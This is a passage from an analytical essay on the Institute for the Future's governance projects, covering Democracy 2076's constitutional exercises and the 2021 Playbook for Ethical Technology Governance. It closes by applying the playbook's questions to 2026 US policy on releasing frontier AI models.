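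The convention is weak evidence for the effects of inclusive design. Dunagan compares its assumptions with those of the 55 white men who met in Philadelphia in 1787, but 236 years of science and politics also separate the two groups. To see what inclusion itself had changed, the organisers would have needed a less diverse group to do the same exercises at the same time. The institute's essay also lacks a breakdown of the participants and their answers by gender, which is needed to answer the question about women that started the project.

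Ten people are also too few to represent a country, even when organisers choose them at random. About 35% of the time, a random draw of ten would include no one from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. In Austin, the organisers picked the participants themselves. The 26 values include neither liberty, which is one of the aims in the 1787 preamble, nor security. A group with more conservatives or libertarians might well have named both.

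A year earlier, the National Constitution Center had tried another kind of inclusion by asking conservative, progressive and libertarian teams of legal scholars to draft amendments. *The NCC’s Constitutional Convention Reports* (2022) presents the amendments that all three teams adopted. The convention included only legal scholars, but it tested whether political opponents could agree on a text.

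The Austin participants went on to imagine institutions, and IFTF promised to describe them in a second essay, but it does not appear to have published one. The public account ends with the preambles, so readers cannot judge whether empathy and ancestral wisdom lead to a workable legislature.

### Democracy 2076

Some of the ideas from Austin reached a larger project, Democracy 2076, which Aditi Juneja founded in July 2023 to work towards a US constitution suited to the country's 300th anniversary. Juneja (2024) explained in *Reimagining for Democracy for the Year 2076* that she thought pro-democracy groups had mostly treated long-term constitutional ideas as thought exercises, and that she wanted her project to lead to a campaign.

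Her organisation first ran its full exercise over four days in Santa Fe in December 2023. The 53 participants came from 41 states and Washington, DC, and 39 of them worked at state level. Dunagan took part, as did Levinson. Democracy 2076's *A Constitution for 2076 Facilitation Guide* sets out what participants do:

1. Over dinner, they name three values for a constitution and three things they believe about human nature, and begin to think about a preamble.
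2. Each group receives a version of one of Dator's four futures, set in 2076. Its members work out how people live in that world, and each invents a character who lives there.
3. The group reads a menu of constitutional ideas and chooses three amendments that would encourage the good features of its world and prevent the bad ones.
4. The group considers forecasts about population, climate, and work and inequality, and chooses three more amendments after each.

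The dinner questions closely resemble the toolkit's, but the later steps are more practical. Participants amend the Constitution instead of replacing it, and they can borrow from existing institutions. The menu cites Ireland's citizens' assembly, Switzerland's seven-member executive and Germany's balanced-budget rule, among many others. Participants may also change the menu's proposals or add their own.

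Democracy 2076 counted 68 different amendments from the eight groups, in 11 categories. Although the groups were planning for very different futures, at least one group in every scenario wanted to reduce income inequality, to change how the country chooses representatives and passes laws, and to protect the natural environment. Some of this agreement probably came from the menu, since about 18 of the 24 amendments that groups chose in the first round closely match an item on it. The participants also had much in common politically, and the organisers noticed that freedom and security, the two values missing in Austin, were poorly represented among their values.

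In a survey at the start of the event, 7.5% of participants thought the democracy movement's current reform proposals could meet the challenges of the next 50 years. By the end, nearly 75% were confident that a set of solutions exists. Juneja reports these figures together, but they come from different questions, and a person could reject today's reforms while believing that better ones exist. Participants' average rating of present institutions barely changed, from 2 to 1.93 out of 5. The online sessions went badly, and all 17 people who joined by video missed at least part of the event.

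At a second meeting in June 2024, participants planned how to ratify amendments on guaranteed rights, elections and Congress. They drew 22 maps, each showing 38 states that might ratify an amendment. Democracy 2076 (2024) found that the groups consistently left out Mississippi, Arkansas, Oklahoma and Alabama, and that no organisers from Arkansas or Oklahoma attended. Participants' average confidence that amendments would pass within 50 years rose from 3.09 to 3.83. The organisation had received 17 requests to repeat the process elsewhere.

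Planning for ratification revealed conflicts that may not show in a list of values. According to Democracy 2076's *A Constitution for 2076, Part 3* (2025), women's groups, Black organisers and Native communities feared that a coalition broad enough to amend the Constitution would push their concerns aside. When participants discussed abolishing the Senate at a third meeting in June 2025, state organisers pressed for structural change, while congressional specialists pointed to strengths that might be lost. Afterwards, participants rated their understanding of the coalition they needed at 4.46 out of 5, up from 3.82. The organiser ran these surveys itself, among people who chose to attend, and they measure confidence rather than progress towards an amendment.

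IFTF's documented role was in helping to develop the menu. In its guide's acknowledgements, Democracy 2076 thanks Dunagan and the institute for partnering with it to convene eight people who helped develop the menu's ideas. The eight include Ryan, the co-organiser in Austin, and Rachel Maguire, who had spoken at the 2013 convention. Democracy 2076 traces the first brainstorming for the menu to the October 2023 event in Austin.

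Democracy 2076 adapted its versions of Dator's futures from those of the School of International Futures, another foresight organisation, and created the sessions with the firm Altimeter Design Group. The acknowledgements don't mention the toolkit. The menu is the closest thing to a published set of institutional ideas from Austin, but it doesn't distinguish the proposals that began there from those Democracy 2076 added before the Santa Fe meeting.

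## The 2021 playbook for governing artificial intelligence and other new technologies

In early 2021 the lab published *A Playbook for Ethical Technology Governance* (Lipsett, Becker and Dunagan, 2021), a guide for officials who have to use or regulate new technology under the constitution they already have. It describes present institutions as products of a slower and less complex world, much as Dunagan did when he founded the lab, but proposes a milder remedy. It points out that governments already regulate airlines, financial markets, medicines and nuclear power, and argues that they can manage digital technology too if officials hold to their ethical principles and build foresight into regulation. This fits poorly with the lab's founding argument that the failures of government are structural, but it gave the lab something to offer ordinary officials, such as a county employee who can't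 replace the US Constitution but may well have to write the rules for police software.

### From the Ethical OS to the playbook

The playbook grew out of the Ethical OS, a toolkit that IFTF's Digital Intelligence Lab produced for technology companies in 2018. The toolkit was meant to help developers imagine how a product might cause harm before they released it. Its *Ethical OS Risk Mitigation Manual* covered eight "risk zones" where the institute most expected unwelcome consequences.

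IFTF also tried the Ethical OS with the California legislature, the US Conference of Mayors and local governments, and then received requests for a public-sector version. The Tingari-Silverton Foundation, which later funded the Austin convention, supported the work. Lipsett and colleagues added five values that public servants commonly swear to uphold: integrity, honesty, objectivity, loyalty to the public's interests over their own, and stewardship of public resources.

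The playbook belongs to a wider movement for anticipatory governance, which means building foresight into public decisions so that officials consider rules before a technology's harms are widespread. Lipsett and colleagues trace the idea to the futurist Alvin Toffler, who began arguing for "anticipatory democracy" in the late 1960s. Using social media as an example, they ask what governments might have done in 2016 if they had foreseen the platforms' effects on elections and had the power to act. A workbook can help regulators foresee harm, but they still need legal authority, money and political support to prevent it.

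*After the toolkit* (Kimbell and Vesnić-Alujević, 2020), an introduction to a journal issue on the future of government, quotes Leon Fuerth's definition of anticipatory governance as "a system of institutions, rules and norms" for using foresight to reduce risk and respond early. The playbook is at most one component of such a system. A city would also need a rule on when staff must do the exercise, and someone with a duty to act on the result. The OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation Governance* (2020) sets governments the more active goal of shaping the future through innovation as well as studying it. Lipsett and colleagues mention the OECD's work with approval, but their playbook is mainly an aid to discussion.

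### How the playbook works

The playbook's scenarios draw on trend research and interviews with people in government, technology and business. The playbook reports that the interviews confirmed a "severe lack of knowledge" about how to identify emerging ethical issues, but it doesn't give the number of interviews. Each of the five risk zones has one scenario set in 2022 and one set in 2032.

| Risk zone | 2022 | 2032 |
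|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | Police arrest the wrong man after a facial-recognition match | A system flags people as threats and disables their cars |
| Public health | A city must use wearables and school sensors to address a mental health crisis | A social media company offers help in a pandemic if it can become the state's main health care provider |
| Equity and inclusion | Reparations payments fail to reach people without bank accounts | School software steers students without good internet access at home towards low-paid careers |
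| Artificial intelligence | A city targets messages at individual residents | An algorithm rations access to the roads |
| Climate | Hackers disrupt a utility that manages home micro-grids | Volunteers' drones warn residents of pollution before the city does |

A team reads a scenario without debating how likely it is, then fills in a decision tree with nine boxes. The team writes down a decision, one good outcome and one bad outcome. For the bad outcome, it adds a response and something it could have done differently. It then imagines one good and one bad outcome that might follow from the first good one, and does the same for the new bad outcome.

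Afterwards, the team discusses four to six questions about the scenario and checks its choices against the civil service values. It also considers where those choices fall between pairs of competing democratic goods, such as expertise and mass opinion, or the present and the future. Lipsett and colleagues took the pairs from the writer Astra Taylor.

### A wrongful arrest

Lipsett and colleagues work through one tree themselves. A county has begun using facial recognition on surveillance footage. On the system's recommendation, police arrest a Black resident at work and question him for hours before they discover that the system has misidentified him. Activists want the state to ban the technology. The user's job is to propose public, enforceable guidelines for it. The nine boxes read roughly as follows:

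1. **Decision:** create an oversight office that must approve any warrant or arrest based on AI or facial recognition.
2. **Good outcome:** the office prevents most false arrests that result from algorithmic bias.
3. **Bad outcome:** investigations with the technology become so slow and expensive that police rarely use it.
4. **Response:** examine how the courts issue warrants, and check whether other programmes explain a fall in crime.
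5. **What to do differently:** start with the most suitable types of case, and extend the system only as it proves valid.
6. **Further good outcome:** residents and police trust each other more.
7. **Further bad outcome:** the office gains power, it clashes with the police, and human bias and corruption return.
8. **Response:** enforce anti-corruption rules and let independent watchdogs monitor the system.
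9. **What to do differently:** work more closely with police leaders when writing the regulations.

The exercise produces some sensible ideas. A team that had thought only about biased software might not have planned a gradual introduction or asked who would oversee the overseers. But the tree omits an obvious safeguard, which is for the police to treat a match as a lead and require independent evidence before any arrest. That might have protected this man without creating a new office.

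The scenario's wording also narrows the choice. The county wants the guidelines "to counter the movement to ban this technology", so the activists' proposal is ruled out before the team begins. One discussion question asks when a ban would be right, but by then the team has filled in a tree about how to keep the system. Other scenarios in the playbook are similarly restrictive. In the mental health scenario, the user has little choice about installing the sensors, and in the traffic scenario the task is to make an existing programme more popular.

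The tree also has no place for numbers, though some of the dilemmas depend on them. In the 2032 law enforcement scenario, the user considers a system that tracks residents' movements, speech and purchases to find people who may become violent. Suppose a city of one million contains ten such people. If the system catches all ten and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 innocent residents are flagged, and roughly one flagged person in 1,000 is dangerous. Lipsett and colleagues ask how officials can "ensure" there are no false positives. Since no such system is perfect, officials would do better to ask how many errors they would accept and what should happen to the people wrongly flagged.

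### The two AI scenarios

In the 2022 scenario, a new mayor has the city's communications department use AI to analyse each resident's preferences. The utility company advertises electric vehicle rebates to households that seem likely to buy a car. The health department keeps "Restaurant Week" announcements from people who opposed masks. Some residents object that the city is trying to control all behaviour, and the user must write guidelines for departments.

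Effective persuasion can conflict with equal treatment. Targeting may get more people to do things that benefit everyone, but the city then decides what each resident gets to know. The two examples need different rules. Households that the software rates as unlikely to buy a car may never hear of a rebate they could claim, and the city could largely fix this by publishing every offer in one place. The health department's targeting is worse because it withholds public information from people based on their opinions. A reasonable guideline would let departments send extra messages to chosen groups but not hide general announcements from anyone.

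In the 2032 scenario, an algorithm tells residents every week how they may use the roads. Some have full access, some may travel only in self-driving carpools, and some must stay off the roads except in emergencies. Banning 1% of commuters each day has cut congestion and commuting times by 40%. People love the lighter traffic but hate being banned. The user may give a month's notice of bans or sell exemptions.

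Here a large shared benefit conflicts with individual freedom and fairness. In a city with 100,000 commuters, 1,000 must stay off the roads each day. If everyone takes an equal turn, many people would accept missing two or three working days a year to have a 30-minute commute instead of a 50-minute one on the other days.

Equal turns may not produce a 40% cut, however. Such a small ban would probably have that effect only if the algorithm chose drivers whose routes cause the worst jams. The playbook's reading list includes a news story headlined "Gridlock traced to just a few commuters". If all the bans fell on the same 5,000 people, each would be off the road one working day in five. Selling exemptions would make this less fair. If 300 of the day's 1,000 banned drivers paid to drive, the city would have to accept more congestion or ban 300 others, most likely people who couldn't afford to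 pay. Lipsett and colleagues ask about the advantage to the privileged, but not about how the algorithm chooses whom to ban, which mostly determines how fair the scheme is.

### Why the authors dropped the Futures Wheel

The playbook originally used the Futures Wheel, a standard foresight exercise. A group writes an event in the middle of a page, surrounds it with direct consequences, adds the consequences of those, and draws connections between them. If each item leads to three more, three rounds produce 39 consequences. The authors tested this version on experts and colleagues, who needed a facilitator or a long explanation to use it. The Institute for the Future wanted officials to be able to work alone, so the authors replaced the wheel with the simpler tree, which has four outcomes.

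The institute admits that the tree hides nuance and that people may disagree about which outcomes are positive. In the wrongful arrest example, the tree lists rare police use of facial recognition as a bad outcome, but the activists who wanted a ban would consider it a success. The institute judged the loss of nuance worthwhile because the tree gives people an easy way to start.

A branch of the tree also ends once it reaches a response to a bad outcome, although responses often cause the next problem. Teams can drift away from the original decision as well. Lipsett's (2021) conference slides, *Anticipating Risk, Regulating Tech*, work through the scenario about pollution drones, in which the health department proposes lengthy regulation of a popular warning system. Her tree begins with an advisory committee of residents, scientists and officials. Activists then object that the city is co-opting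 residents, and later the residents have good ideas that the city has no money for. These problems are plausible, but the tree leaves open whether the city should regulate the drones.

### Evidence of use and evidence of better decisions

Lipsett and colleagues report that nearly 20 technology companies, start-up incubators and universities had used the Ethical OS, among them Google, Intel and Mozilla. They don't describe how those organisations used it, so a company that held a single workshop would count as a user, as would one that checked every new product. Dunagan and Lipsett (2021) wrote in *A Playbook for Ethical Technology Governance*, a dated version of IFTF's essay on the playbook, that the institute had used the Ethical OS "with" the California legislature and the mayors, which suggests that IFTF led sessions for them. That shows interest, but it doesn't show that a legislature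 or a city changed a decision.

There is little evidence that anyone has used the Institute for the Future's *Playbook For Ethical Tech Governance* (2021), and there appears to be no independent evaluation of it. Its acknowledgements list 12 collaborators, playtesters and reviewers, including officials from San Francisco and Austin, Facebook's AI policy director in a personal capacity, and Kiran Jain, who had spoken at the 2013 convention. They helped improve the playbook, so they weren't independent judges of it. Online catalogues list the playbook, but not always accurately. The Digital Government Hub's entry describes a document about "pet governance", in which digital systems manage people much as owners manage pets.

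The lab is not unusual in this respect. In January 2021 the Association of Professional Futurists set up a 24-member task force on evaluating foresight, and the task force acknowledged in its report that the field had been slow to adopt systematic evaluation.

Kimbell and Vesnić-Alujević are cautious about toolkits in general. They introduce six papers on projects in Europe, Latin America and Australia, and conclude from them that foresight and design are "not reducible to a 'toolkit' for government". The methods involve judgements about what counts as evidence, and these often conflict with how officials normally work. People also have unequal resources, so it matters whose visions of the future dominate. They think governments need some capacity for anticipation, but they decline to argue that these methods benefit officials' work and want readers to consider such claims carefully. They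 wrote before the playbook appeared, but their warning applies to it because officials can complete the whole exercise without involving anyone who would live with the result.

Research on scenarios in computing has grown quickly but doesn't fill the gap. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a systematic review from 2025, screened 555 records, nearly all from the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library, and kept 59 papers published over about ten years. They sorted the papers by main purpose:

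- 22 gathered the needs and values of people with a stake in a technology
- 12 helped marginalised groups imagine technological futures
- 10 encouraged ethical reflection
- 10 anticipated threats and risks
- 5 explored how people perceived new technologies

AI was the main subject of 21 papers in the review, all but one of them from 2022 or later. Participants only gave feedback or chose among set options in 21 papers, and shared or held authority over the results in five. The playbook's purpose is closest to ethical reflection and the anticipation of risks, which many of the reviewed papers also pursued. But the review classifies researchers' aims and doesn't measure whether the scenarios improved anyone's decisions. Its limited search also leaves out most policy research, where such a test might have appeared.

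A fair test of the playbook would not be hard to design. Researchers could give several teams of officials the same pending decision and have half use the playbook while the others spent the same time in ordinary discussion. A year later, the researchers would check which teams had foreseen the problems that arose. This would be a more reliable measure than judges' ratings, since the judges of the Mars designs disagreed so much.

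### The playbook and AI governance in 2026

Most of the playbook's cases concern a public body that buys, uses or regulates a particular system. By 2026, governments also had to decide how tightly to control the release of the most capable general-purpose models. The playbook's questions can be applied to current United States policy on such releases, although the lab had no apparent part in that policy.

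President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies use a classified benchmark to assess the hacking abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to select. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

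Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the arrangement is now voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

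Several of the playbook's questions still apply:

- Lipsett and colleagues ask how a government can assess an algorithm that belongs to a private firm, and how to build a team to evaluate the risks. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the order leaves the resources and roles for the benchmark unclear.
- In the pandemic scenario they ask who is liable if hackers steal the data. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive details of AI models.
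- They also ask how officials would involve the public in a decision. The public can contribute little to a framework it is not allowed to read.

In the decision tree, requesting early access turns out well if government testers find a dangerous ability before the model spreads. It turns out badly if major developers decline to take part, a risk the Congressional Research Service also raises. Officials might then respond with compulsory powers, or wish they had asked Congress for clear authority at the start. The tree doesn't show how a compulsory measure against one company also changes the way the next interprets a "voluntary" request. The Center for American Progress believes this happened to OpenAI, but OpenAI described its limited launch as part of its continuing work with the government, so its motives are uncertain.

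None of the playbook's questions covers where an official's power to stop a release comes from. According to a legal analysis at Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override for any such restriction. It also worries that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other. This would violate the playbook's general calls for integrity and objectivity, but those would not give the excluded party a way to find out or appeal.

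Officials who control releases also need to state the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release freely, and the playbook does not help them set that threshold. It does not deal with other countries either, because its users work mostly for cities, counties and states. The decisions in its scenarios can usually be reversed. For example, a county that regrets buying facial recognition can cancel the contract. But officials cannot recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers needed to run it.
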